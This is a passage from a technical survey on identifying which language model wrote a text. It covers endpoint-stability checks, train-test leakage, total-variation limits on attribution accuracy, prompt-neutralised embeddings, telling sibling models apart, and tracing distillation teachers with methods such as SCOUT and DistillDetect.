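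To catch such changes, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model. Each check takes 800 short requests. They embed the answers and compare them with those from an earlier check, using the energy distance:

E = 2 · mean|X − Y| − mean|X − X′| − mean|Y − Y′|

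X and X′ are embeddings of answers from the earlier check, and Y and Y′ are embeddings from the new one. If nothing has changed, answers from different checks are on average as far apart as answers from the same check, so E is close to zero. The system adds up E over all prompts, then shuffles the answers between the two checks many times to see how often a random split produces a total as large.

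In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues replaced a model with a newer version, changed the software that ran it, or stored its weights with 8 bits instead of 16. The system detected each change at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They also monitored several companies that served the same Kimi K2 model in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, was stable throughout, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change. References collected from one provider may therefore be a poor match for another provider's copy of the same model.

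Comparing hundreds of answers can reveal shifts far too small to affect the match of a single text. A detected shift is a good reason to collect new outputs and check whether they still match the old centroid, but it doesn't prove that the centroid is useless.

System prompts can make even a fresh reference unsuitable. Li and colleagues ran 12 newer models, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash, under 18 system prompts, several of them long and taken from real services. When they collected LLMmap's references under one general prompt, it picked the right model out of 27 candidates only 36.6% of the time. With references from the other system prompts, it was right 57.4% of the time, though having only 12 candidates may explain part of the gain. Both figures are well below the 81.26% from LLMmap's own test. Pasquini and colleagues had averaged each reference over many simulated applications, but their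 system prompts were mostly shorter and simpler.

AdaptPrint queries the candidate models during the test instead of using stored references. It asks the service a question from the service's own field, then has every candidate answer the same question, continue the service's answer and respond to a follow-up. With three starting questions per service, it picked the correct model from the 27 candidates 80.6% of the time. Every candidate therefore has to be available on the day of the test.

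Providers regularly retire models, so continued access is not guaranteed. *When the Model Retires* (2026) looked at open-source applications that had switched away from retired models and found that four in five switched only after the model was shut off. An auditor who waits that long cannot collect more references unless someone has kept the weights. The auditor should also save the original outputs, not just their vectors, because those outputs are needed to compute new centroids if the encoder is retrained. Old references remain useful after a model is updated, because a disputed text may have come from the earlier version.

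## What happens when inputs or outputs are nearly the same?

If a test repeats prompts from the training data, an encoder can score well by recognising an answer's topic instead of the model that produced it. If two models give nearly the same answer, no encoder can reliably tell which one wrote it. But overlap can also help an auditor who knows the prompt and can give it to every candidate model. The auditor can then subtract what all the answers share and compare what is left.

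### When the test repeats the training prompts

Suppose model A usually recommends pan-frying salmon and model B usually recommends baking it. A researcher puts answers to "How do I cook salmon?" in the training data and answers to "What's the best way to cook salmon?" in the test data. An encoder can then identify A's test answer because it recommends pan-frying. This raises the test score, but nothing the encoder has learned from the salmon answers would help it identify which model wrote a text about tax.

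*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) measured how closely models repeat themselves. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each analysed 55 political statements five times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word-frequency similarity between two analyses of the same statement by the same model averaged 0.589. When the same model analysed different statements, the average was 0.104, hardly more than the 0.082 for analyses by different models. If the same statements appear in both the training and test data, most test texts therefore have a close match in the training data that is labelled with the correct model.

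Leakage is less of a risk if every model answers each prompt only once, because the closest matches in training are then other models' answers, and recognising the content points to the wrong source. It becomes a problem when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly or answers several versions of it. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used templates to make 4,000 versions of programming tasks and had eight models solve each one. It used 80% of the programs for training and 20% for validation. If versions of one template fall on both sides of such a split, a classifier can learn a model's usual solution to that task.

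The remedy is to split the data by prompt instead of by text:

1. Group prompts that are the same or nearly the same, including rewordings and translations.
2. Add to each group every answer from every model, along with any edited copies.
3. Put the whole group in either the training data or the test data.

Modarres and colleagues followed this procedure. They dropped one near-duplicate from their 800 prompts and, for the cross-language tests, kept translations of test prompts out of the training data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) instead deleted near-duplicate texts, about 0.1% of their data, and split the rest at random.

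Dietrich also measured how much leakage inflates a score by comparing two versions of a test. In both, an ordinary classifier assigned each analysis to Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral or a fifth category that pooled the two remaining models. One version allowed different analyses of the same statement to appear in both the training and test data, and the other did not.

| Training texts | F1 with shared statements | F1 with separate statements |
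|---|---|---|
| About 220 | 0.941 | 0.866 |
| About 440 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| About 660 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| About 880 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

With 220 training texts, letting the training and test texts share statements cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.134 to 0.059. With 440 or more, it made almost no difference. The classifier probably needs enough examples to learn patterns that hold across statements, and until it has them, close matches help it a lot. Leakage is therefore most worrying in tests with few reference texts, where researchers also most often recommend embeddings. Dietrich did not test metric learning.

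The classifier reached an F1 of 0.978 on 24 new statements, but these came from the same categories as the training statements, so they were not very different from them. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) describes the same problem with human authors, where topics treated as separate can still share names and keywords, as in a well-known collection of fan fiction.

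Removing near-duplicates does not remove every shortcut. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts. Keeping groups of near-duplicates on one side of the split lowered F1 by only 0.005 for one classifier and 0.006 for another. Formatting was a much larger problem. In three collections, the human texts had kept line breaks from their source files, while most machine texts were a single block. In one of these collections, checking for a double space separated human from machine texts with 99% accuracy.

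A classifier with access to the line breaks scored at least 0.995 on those three collections. On four collections without this difference, its F1 was 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label. Standardising the formatting before training raised the average to 0.652. Formatting differences could cause the same error in model attribution if a researcher collects one model's texts from a website and another's directly from the provider.

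Shared content within the training data helps, which is why same-prompt negatives work. It causes trouble only when it appears in both the training and test data. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) trained a detector on real photos and generated images with the same content. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and generated images) was about 20% higher than when the generated training images came from text prompts.

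### The limit when two models write the same thing

A careful split makes a measured score more trustworthy, but it cannot add evidence that the outputs lack. The total variation distance, or TV, determines how much evidence one output can provide. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of outputs:

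TV = max over E of |A(E) − B(E)|

E is a set of possible outputs, and A(E) is the probability that an output from model A is in E. TV is 0 if the two models are equally likely to produce any given output, and 1 if they never produce the same output.

Suppose that a disputed output is equally likely to come from A or B. Any rule for naming the source amounts to choosing a set E, attributing the outputs in E to A and attributing all others to B. The rule is right if A produced the output and it is in E, or if B produced it and it is not in E:

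accuracy = ½ · A(E) + ½ · (1 − B(E)) = ½ + ½ · (A(E) − B(E))

The difference A(E) − B(E) cannot exceed TV, so the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2

A rule reaches this limit by attributing each output to the model that produces it more often.

No embedding can raise the limit. The encoder computes its vector from the output alone, so any rule for identifying the model from the vector is also a rule for identifying it from the output, and the formula already covers all such rules. An encoder can make identification harder by giving similar vectors to outputs whose differences would help tell the models apart.

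As an example, two models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with these probabilities.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 90% | 90% |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 10% | 0% |
| "It's Canberra." | 0% | 10% |

The set that separates the models best contains only "The capital is Canberra.", which gives a TV of 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 55%. Counting gives the same result. If each model gives 100 answers, 20 of the 200 have distinctive wording that identifies the model with certainty. The other 180 are all "Canberra", and guessing gets 90 of them right, for a total of 110 out of 200.

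The average hides how much accuracy differs between answers. In this example, an auditor who names a model only when the wording is distinctive would never be wrong, but would decline to name one 90% of the time. Guessing also gets harder with more candidates. If eight models all said "Canberra" 90% of the time and each had its own wording for the rest, the best possible accuracy would be about 21%.

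Verification faces the same limit. The share of genuine outputs that a system accepts can exceed its false acceptance rate by at most TV. If the auditor allows a false acceptance rate of 1% in the Canberra example, the system can accept no more than 11% of A's genuine answers. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, apply TV to the separation of human from machine text. They suggest that a plagiarism detector should catch over 90% of machine texts with a false positive rate below 1%, which requires a TV of more than 0.89. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) sets out their bound on the AUROC:

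AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² / 2

For a TV of 0.1, this is only 0.595.

### More outputs raise the limit

These limits apply to a single output. If the auditor has n independent answers and knows that one model gave them all, the Canberra example becomes much easier. The answers fail to identify the model only if every one of them is "Canberra", which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. The best accuracy is therefore

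1 − 0.9ⁿ / 2

or 83% for 10 answers and 98% for 30. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves the general result: as long as two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of n independent outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast. The word "independent" is important here, because asking the same question again does not help if the model always returns the same answer.

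In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain with real models. They collected answers by 100 models to 500 varied prompts and kept all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split. In their system, another language model reads each prompt and answer without being retrained. A simple classifier turns that model's internal numbers into a probability for each of the 100 candidates, and the system averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all available answers.

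| Answers available | READER | Fine-tuned text classifier | General-purpose sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 33.0% | 11.9–19.1% |
| 100 | 96.2% | 56.8% | 70.6–79.0% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. All the methods received the same prompts and answers, but the sentence embeddings had lost evidence that READER could still use. Their low scores on single answers therefore do not reflect a low limit on how accurately a model can be identified from one answer.

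*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that attribution can be impossible even with unlimited data. Its conclusion differs because it treats each model as a set of possible outputs, a method from formal language theory. If A and B can both give all three answers about Canberra, their sets are identical, and no list of answers can separate them. Counting how often each answer occurs can still tell the models apart if the frequencies differ.

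### Tasks that leave little choice

Nobody can calculate TV directly for long texts, because there are too many possible texts. But accuracy should fall when a task leaves little room for outputs to vary, and Modarres and colleagues found a large drop. They prepared 40 prompts for each of five tasks and trained an ordinary classifier on their other prompts, using all their features together. With eight candidate models, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

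| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument and advice | 95.31% |
| Creative writing | 87.81% |
| Explanation | 84.69% |
| Combining four supplied notes (source synthesis) | 39.38% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.94% |

Rewritten passages are harder to attribute than advice because the model has to keep the meaning, so much of the content and structure comes from the original passage. When a model gives advice, it chooses its own arguments, examples and order. La Cava and Tagarelli's detector had the same difficulty with rewrites on OpenTuringBench, where it scored lowest on human articles that the models had revised.

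Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar tasks, because the classifier had trained on other collections of prompts, so these percentages don't establish the limits. The averages also hide differences between models. The classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's syntheses and 75% of its rewritings, but only 15% of GPT-4.1's syntheses and 12.5% of its rewritings. These results don't show that an auditor could trust the answer "Claude", because a classifier that gave this answer for every synthesis would also recognise all of Claude's.

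The kind of task can matter more than the length of the text when an auditor tries to identify the model. If a model polishes a person's own draft, the result may contain little trace of the model, even if it runs to several pages.

### How alike are models' open-ended answers?

Different models often give similar answers, even to open-ended prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. They compared the answers using text-embedding-3-small, a general-purpose embedding that Modarres and colleagues also tested. For pairs of different models, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies.

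Some answers shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, produced the same nine words. Given only that motto, the best any method could do is name the model that produces it more often.

High similarity doesn't always mean that two answers express the same idea, however. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and selected pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and at about the same length.

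Some convergence remains after allowing for this. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the share was 20% to 32% among pairs with different ideas. Neither team has a usable set of human answers, so we can't tell from these data whether the models are more alike than people would be.

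Models can be identifiable even when they express similar ideas. Two answers can both compare time to a river but differ in many small choices of wording. Modarres and colleagues took two of their four prompt collections from the dataset that Jiang and colleagues built, and on those two their classifier identified the correct model out of eight more than 80% of the time. The comparison between the studies is rough because they used different sets of models.

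When the prompts differ, the general-purpose embedding hardly reflects those choices, and an answer's position depends almost entirely on its prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models.

### Subtracting what the answers share

If the prompt dominates the embedding, removing its effect should make the source easier to see. Modarres and colleagues did this by averaging the embeddings of all K candidates' answers to a prompt and subtracting the average from each one:

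e′(p, m) = e(p, m) − (1/K) · Σ_j e(p, j)

Here e(p, m) is the embedding of model m's answer to prompt p. The result, which they call a prompt-neutralised embedding, represents how the model's answer differs from the typical answer to that prompt.

In a two-dimensional example, three models answer one prompt about salmon and one about tax. The average embedding is (10, 2) for salmon and (2, 10) for tax.

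| Answer | Embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| A on salmon | (11, 2) | (1, 0) |
| B on salmon | (10, 3) | (0, 1) |
| C on salmon | (9, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| A on tax | (3, 10) | (1, 0) |
| B on tax | (2, 11) | (0, 1) |
| C on tax | (1, 9) | (−1, −1) |

Before subtraction, A's salmon answer is 1.4 units from B's salmon answer and 11.3 units from A's tax answer. After subtraction, the distance between A's two answers is zero. With real embeddings, the two answers would not match exactly, because a model's tendencies vary from prompt to prompt.

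Subtraction raised eight-way accuracy from 66.04% to 83.75%, slightly above the score for all the ordinary features together. The gain varied by task and was larger across languages, where average accuracy rose from 30.58% to 53.03%.

| Task | Embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and advice | 72.19% | 93.75% |
| Creative writing | 68.75% | 92.19% |
| Explanation | 55.00% | 86.56% |
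| Source synthesis | 26.25% | 53.13% |
| Rewriting | 30.31% | 48.75% |

Subtraction beat all the ordinary features combined by about 13 percentage points on rewriting and synthesis prompts. The answers therefore contained more evidence of their source than the earlier scores indicated, but shared content had obscured it. About half of the attributions were still wrong.

This doesn't break the TV limit, because the prompt-neutralised embedding uses more than the disputed output. Suppose model A answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, while model B does the reverse. If both questions are equally common, an auditor who sees only "yes" learns nothing about which model produced it, but one who also knows the question can identify the model with certainty.

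An auditor who has only a found paragraph can seldom use the method, because it requires running every candidate on the original prompt, including any instructions or documents that came with it. Leaving out a candidate changes the average. Without C, the average for salmon would be (10.5, 2.5), and A's answer would move from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so it would no longer match a reference computed with all three. Modarres and colleagues therefore treat the method as a diagnostic tool. It suits an examiner who can choose the questions and query all the candidates, as AdaptPrint does.

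### Why one encoder cannot serve both purposes

The encoder for a content fingerprint must give near-duplicates almost the same vector, so it must ignore small differences, including those that a model fingerprint relies on to identify the source.

The triplet loss makes the conflict exact. Take three texts: A's rewriting of a passage, B's rewriting of the same passage, and A's rewriting of a different one. Let A's first text be the anchor, and let d_B and d_A be its distances to the texts by B and A. To match content, training treats B's text as the positive. To identify the source, it treats A's other text as the positive. With margin λ, the losses are

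content loss = max(d_B − d_A + λ, 0)

source loss = max(d_A − d_B + λ, 0)

The two losses add up to at least 2λ, whatever the distances. With a margin of λ = 0.5, an encoder that brings the content loss to zero has a source loss of at least 1. More data or a larger network cannot lower this bound, because the same pair has opposite labels in the two tasks.

The choice of training pairs therefore determines which purpose an encoder serves. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of work mostly on human authors, cites an experiment with blogs in which negatives chosen for their content raised the attribution score from 0.393 to 0.447. The content may not need to match closely. When Wegmann and colleagues took negatives from the same Reddit forum instead of the same conversation, their encoder's AUROC on the same-conversation test was only 0.01 lower.

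An auditor who needs both functions should use two encoders and store both vectors. A content encoder is also the right tool for finding near-duplicates before a split. Suzuki, Ri and Takase used a general-purpose text embedding for this.

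## Can it tell a model from its distilled or fine-tuned relatives?

DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two steps. DeepSeek trained the Alibaba model on texts generated by its own R1, and another group then trained the result further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen models with similar histories.

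Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, as DeepSeek did here. An auditor may then ask which model wrote a text (DeepScaleR) and which model supplied that model's training data (R1). If the student writes like its teacher, an auditor who has enrolled only the teacher will name the wrong author, but the match is still evidence about where the student's training data came from. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's, but it may have detected Kimi K3's teacher.

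### Siblings in one family

Sun and colleagues trained their ordinary classifier to separate four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. It picked the right size 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 96.3% when the task was to separate four unrelated open models. With only two Qwen2.5 sizes to separate, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14 and 32 billion) to 85.5% (14 and 72 billion).

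Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of related models in each of their eight model families, again with an ordinary classifier. The table shows some of their results with all features combined. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.39% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 62.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.40% |
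| Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 66.65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.09% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.85% |
| Two versions of Mistral Small | 94.37% |

Size is a poor guide to how easily two related models can be told apart. The two Mistral Small models have the same number of parameters and are easy to separate, while Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many as Llama 3.1 8B and is hard to tell from it. The last stage of training probably matters more. Sun and colleagues could distinguish the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version made from it 96.8% of the time. Changing only the sampling method had little effect, and their classifier separated two methods for the same Llama model at most 59.6% of the time.

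Some of these scores would rise with more data. Sun and colleagues, who had far more training texts and a trained encoder, distinguished the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with 77.0% accuracy. Even so, an auditor with one text can often identify the model's family but can identify the specific model only somewhat better than chance.

Metric learning has had the same problem. In WhosAI, different sizes of one architecture had nearly identical centroids. An encoder could learn to separate sibling models if it were trained with their texts as negatives, but it would be worse at recognising their family.

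### Fine-tuning in small steps

To control how closely two models were related, Modarres and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small update ΔW to add to them. They then scaled the update by a strength α:

W = W₀ + α · ΔW

The strength of the fine-tuning update, α, runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the fully fine-tuned one. The experiment used updates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B trained on two collections of mathematics problems, and each model answered the usual prompts at seven strengths from 0.05 to 1. The accuracies below are averages over strengths and collections, and each range covers four sets of features. Guessing would give 50%.

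| Model | Fine-tuned version against the original | Each version against the next weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58–60% | 51–53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68–70% | 55–57% |

Neighbouring Llama versions are close to indistinguishable. Each comparison used 1,598 answers, so its standard error is about 1.25 percentage points, and a single score of 52% could easily be luck. But the small differences add up, and separation from the original grows with α. An auditor who checks a service after every update, and replaces the stored outputs whenever the new version matches them, might never notice the change because the reference would drift along with the model. Keeping the first set of outputs avoids this.

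More text also helps distinguish a model from its relatives. If a classifier is correct on 52% of single texts and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 texts is correct about 90% of the time. This is why tests for silent model substitution pool many outputs. Images may be easier to attribute than text, since Yao and Juarez separated close checkpoints with a mean AUROC above 99%.

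### What students inherit

Sun and colleagues tested inheritance with two experiments. In one, they took the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and trained both on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT. Their classifier had told the two models apart 96.5% of the time. After the training it managed only 59.8%. (The figure happens to match the one for the four Qwen2.5 sizes, but guessing gives 50% here.)

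The other experiment used two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on answers by the finished Llama model and the other on answers by the finished Gemma model. The classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Together, the experiments suggest that, for a model that has just finished its first stage of training, the teacher's text influences the fingerprint more than the student's starting point does.

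Modarres and colleagues found that their classifier could usually tell a student model from its teacher in the three pairs they tested. It separated Llama 3.1 8B from its student Minitron 4B 74.56% of the time, Gemma 2 27B from Gemma 2 2B 77.94% of the time, and Mistral NeMo 12B from its student Minitron 8B 99.62% of the time. The paper's appendix describes the Mistral NeMo teacher as the instruction-following version but does not describe its student that way. If the student was a base model, the 99.62% mostly reflects the difference between a base model and a finished one, which Sun and colleagues also found easy to detect.

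The two sets of results are compatible because Sun and colleagues compared students with each other, while Modarres and colleagues compared students with their teachers. A student can become much more similar to its teacher than to any other model without matching it, because the two differ in size, starting weights and perhaps training data.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose each model's texts scatter along a line around its centroid in a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The best accuracy at telling apart two equally common models whose centroids lie a distance d apart is then

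Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Put a teacher at 0, its students A and B at 1.3 and 1.8, and an unrelated model at 6.

| Pair | Distance | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student A and student B | 0.5 | 60% |
| Teacher and student A | 1.3 | 74% |
| Student A and the unrelated model | 4.7 | 99% |

If the auditor has enrolled only the teacher and the unrelated model, the boundary between them is at 3, and the auditor will attribute about 96% of student A's texts to the teacher. A classifier with student A also enrolled would distinguish its texts from the teacher's 74% of the time. A match between a single text of unknown origin and a widely copied model such as R1 therefore supports only the claim that R1, or some model that learned from its outputs, wrote the text.

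Similarity between two models' outputs also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data, to their five chat models and then trained the classifier with one model left out at a time. When they left out ChatGPT, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's replies to Phi-4. ChatGPT (here GPT-4o) is the older model, so it cannot have learned from Phi-4. An auditor needs release dates or other records to tell teacher from student, and two similar models may both have learned from a third.

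### Tracing the teacher from outputs alone

Jang and colleagues built SCOUT to name a student's teacher when the auditor can see only what the student and the candidate teachers write today. It involves no learned embedding. The vectors consist of counts of grammatical patterns, so the method works like enrolment with hand-made features:

1. The student and every candidate answer the same prompts, 200 in the main tests. SCOUT reads the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
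2. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts all runs of three to five tags. Punctuation and markup stay in, so headings such as "## Step 2:" also form patterns.
3. It averages the counts for each candidate into a profile, much like a centroid, and discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates.
4. It measures the cosine distance from each of the student's answers to each profile.
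5. It compares these distances with those of the other candidates, and names the teacher that is unusually close.

The last step deals with a problem that also troubled LLMmap. Some models write in such a common style that everything lies fairly close to them. For a student S and a candidate T, SCOUT therefore computes

Z(S, T) = (1/N) · Σ_i [ δ_i(S, T) − μ_i(T) ] / σ(T)

Here δ_i(S, T) is the distance from the student's answer to prompt i to T's profile, N is the number of prompts, μ_i(T) is the other candidates' average distance to that profile on the same prompt, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances over all prompts. The method picks the candidate with the lowest Z.

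For example, take one candidate with a common style and another with a distinctive one:

| Candidate | Student's distance | Others' average distance | Spread | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common style | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| Distinctive style | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.0 |

By raw distance, the student is closer to the first candidate. But it is hardly closer to that candidate than other models are, and it is far closer to the second than expected, so SCOUT names the second. SCOUT abstains if the best Z is not ahead of the next by a set gap.

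Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other groups had produced the 12 through further training, mostly reinforcement learning. SCOUT picked R1 from pools of ten candidates for all 12 models on each of four prompt sets, two of mathematics problems and two of general conversation. It also picked R1 for both distilled parents and never for the two original Qwen models. With only five prompts, it averaged 10.7 correct out of 12 on one mathematics set and 11.7 on one conversation set.

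The calibration was essential for conversation. Without it, SCOUT used the same profiles to identify R1 for all 12 descendants on mathematics, but for only two on one conversation set and one on the other. The results also depended on the share of patterns discarded. On one conversation set, SCOUT got all 12 right when it discarded 10% or 15% of the patterns, but only five at 5% and one at 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout, but that setting may not work for an auditor with other candidates. The 12 descendants also share one teacher and two parents, so they are far from 12 independent tests.

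The team tested whether SCOUT declines to name a teacher when the right one is missing. They used two groups of 19 small student models with known teachers, one group trained on mathematics and the other on conversation, and gave SCOUT four candidate teachers. SCOUT named a teacher only when two prompt sets agreed, and it named the right one for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When the team removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never named a wrong one. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 38 independent trials would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, and these trials were not fully independent because the students shared only three teachers.

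### Using an earlier checkpoint

An auditor with more access can ask how the student changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, introduce DistillDetect, which measures how well a student predicts each candidate's texts compared with a reference, ideally the same model before distillation. For a text y, the score is

score(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

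where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average losses per token under the reference and the student. A lower loss means that the model finds the text more probable, so a high score means that training made this kind of text more probable.

Subtracting the student's loss from the reference's corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student's loss is 0.9 on teacher X's texts and 0.5 on teacher Y's, while the reference's losses are 1.3 and 0.55. The scores are then 0.4 for X and 0.05 for Y, so X is the likely teacher even though the student's loss is lower on Y's texts.

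With the correct reference, DistillDetect picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. In one trial, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples. DistillDetect also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models distilled from R1. Using loss without a reference failed for most students, as did comparing embeddings of the student's and the candidates' answers by cosine similarity. The embedding comparison picked the right teacher for every student of Llama 3.3 70B, but for only 16.7% of the students of Qwen3 8B and none of the students of GPT-OSS-120B.

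DistillDetect needs token probabilities from both the student and the reference, which many services do not provide, and the reference must be the right checkpoint. When Jang and colleagues used the already distilled parents as references, it identified R1 for 3 of the 12 descendants on each mathematics set, down from all 12 with the correct references. It did worse because the comparison then measured only changes made after distillation. Even with the correct references, it identified R1 for none of the 12 on one conversation set and 4 on the other.

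The method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. Rawat and colleagues found that accuracy on the R1 students fell from 100% to zero when they used only R1's final answers. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, so the method may work worst on the teachers whose owners most want to detect copying.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than ranking the candidates. A threshold chosen on the 19 students gave the right decision in 85.5% of cases with those students, but only 53.6% of cases with the public R1 students. When the team chose the threshold without using any students of the teacher under test, accuracy on the 19 students was 60.5%, and the method named a wrong teacher for five of them when the true teacher was not among the candidates. A single threshold works poorly because a student of GPT-OSS-120B shows a much stronger signal than a student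 of Llama 3.3 70B.

Rawat and colleagues also applied DistillDetect to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model from March 2025 whose training data are not public. Using the November 2024 preview version as the reference, they found that R1 scored highest among the candidate teachers on both prompt sets. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two QwQ releases, which is consistent with it being a teacher. They treat the result as a lead, not proof, because the candidates may have learned from one another and a model may have several teachers.

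*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the general-purpose encoder CLIP to compare images from a student image generator with those from candidate teachers. The method gives every model an empty prompt and checks whether images that are similar to each other in the student's set are also similar in the teacher's. It raised accuracy by 20% over the best earlier method, and requires the student's weights but only ordinary access to the teachers.

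### Close relatives and second teachers

SCOUT's success at identifying R1 depended on which other models were in the candidate pool. Given seven models trained on R1's outputs and the original ten candidates, it identified R1 for all seven. When Jang and colleagues added the other six R1 students to the pool, it identified R1 for only one. DistillDetect, which uses earlier checkpoints, still identified R1 for six.

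We would expect this from the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Two students of one teacher can resemble each other more than either resembles the teacher, as A and B do in the example on the line. A method that picks the closest candidate will then choose a sibling. Leaving siblings out of the pool hides the problem, but in a real dispute the auditor may not know which candidates are siblings. A cautious auditor could group suspected relatives and report the group.

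Further training on a second teacher's responses causes a different failure, in which SCOUT identifies the new teacher instead of the original. Jang and colleagues trained each of 18 students on 800 responses from a new teacher, with a separate run for each of the two alternative teachers, making 36 runs. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 runs after 40 responses, in 33 after 120, and in all 36 from 200 onward. Its answer did not change for any of the 18 control students, which received more text from their original teacher.

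They then checked whether the first teacher's trace was still detectable. In another 18 runs, with 1,000 new responses each, they removed the second teacher from the candidate pool. Early on, SCOUT identified the first teacher every time. By the end, it did so in only six of the 18 runs, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

Of the 12 descendants correctly attributed to R1, ten went through reinforcement learning or similar training without text from another teacher, and the other two were trained on more text from R1. R1's trace survived this training, but none of the 12 tested whether it would survive training on another teacher's text. Given the results above, a few hundred such texts might have overwritten it.

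Jang and colleagues prove that the (1 + TV) / 2 cap on accuracy also applies to an auditor who must choose between two equally likely training histories. Here TV is the total variation distance between the outputs the two histories lead to. If both lead to the same outputs, the auditor can only guess. A developer may therefore have used another company's outputs even if the test is negative, because the model's present behaviour may contain too little evidence of it.

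### Whose weights are they?

A model can start from one model's weights and learn from text generated by another. DeepScaleR, for example, learned from R1, but its weights descend from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Lineage tests try to trace the weights, because a licence or ownership claim often attaches to them. They rely on behaviour that a model keeps after fine-tuning, compression or merging, even if its style changes.

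Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions for this. Reducing each answer to a choice among fixed options removes wording and formatting, which are the evidence that most text fingerprints rely on. Their method selects questions on which the source model

- chooses the same answer however the options are ordered,
- prefers that answer by a wide margin, so that light fine-tuning is unlikely to change it, and
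- is wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom are.

The third condition matters most for telling lineages apart. Good models agree on correct answers even when they are unrelated, so a shared unusual error is better evidence that one model inherited from another or that both inherited from a common source. The method is named after a technique that uses shared variants to trace how manuscripts descend from one another.

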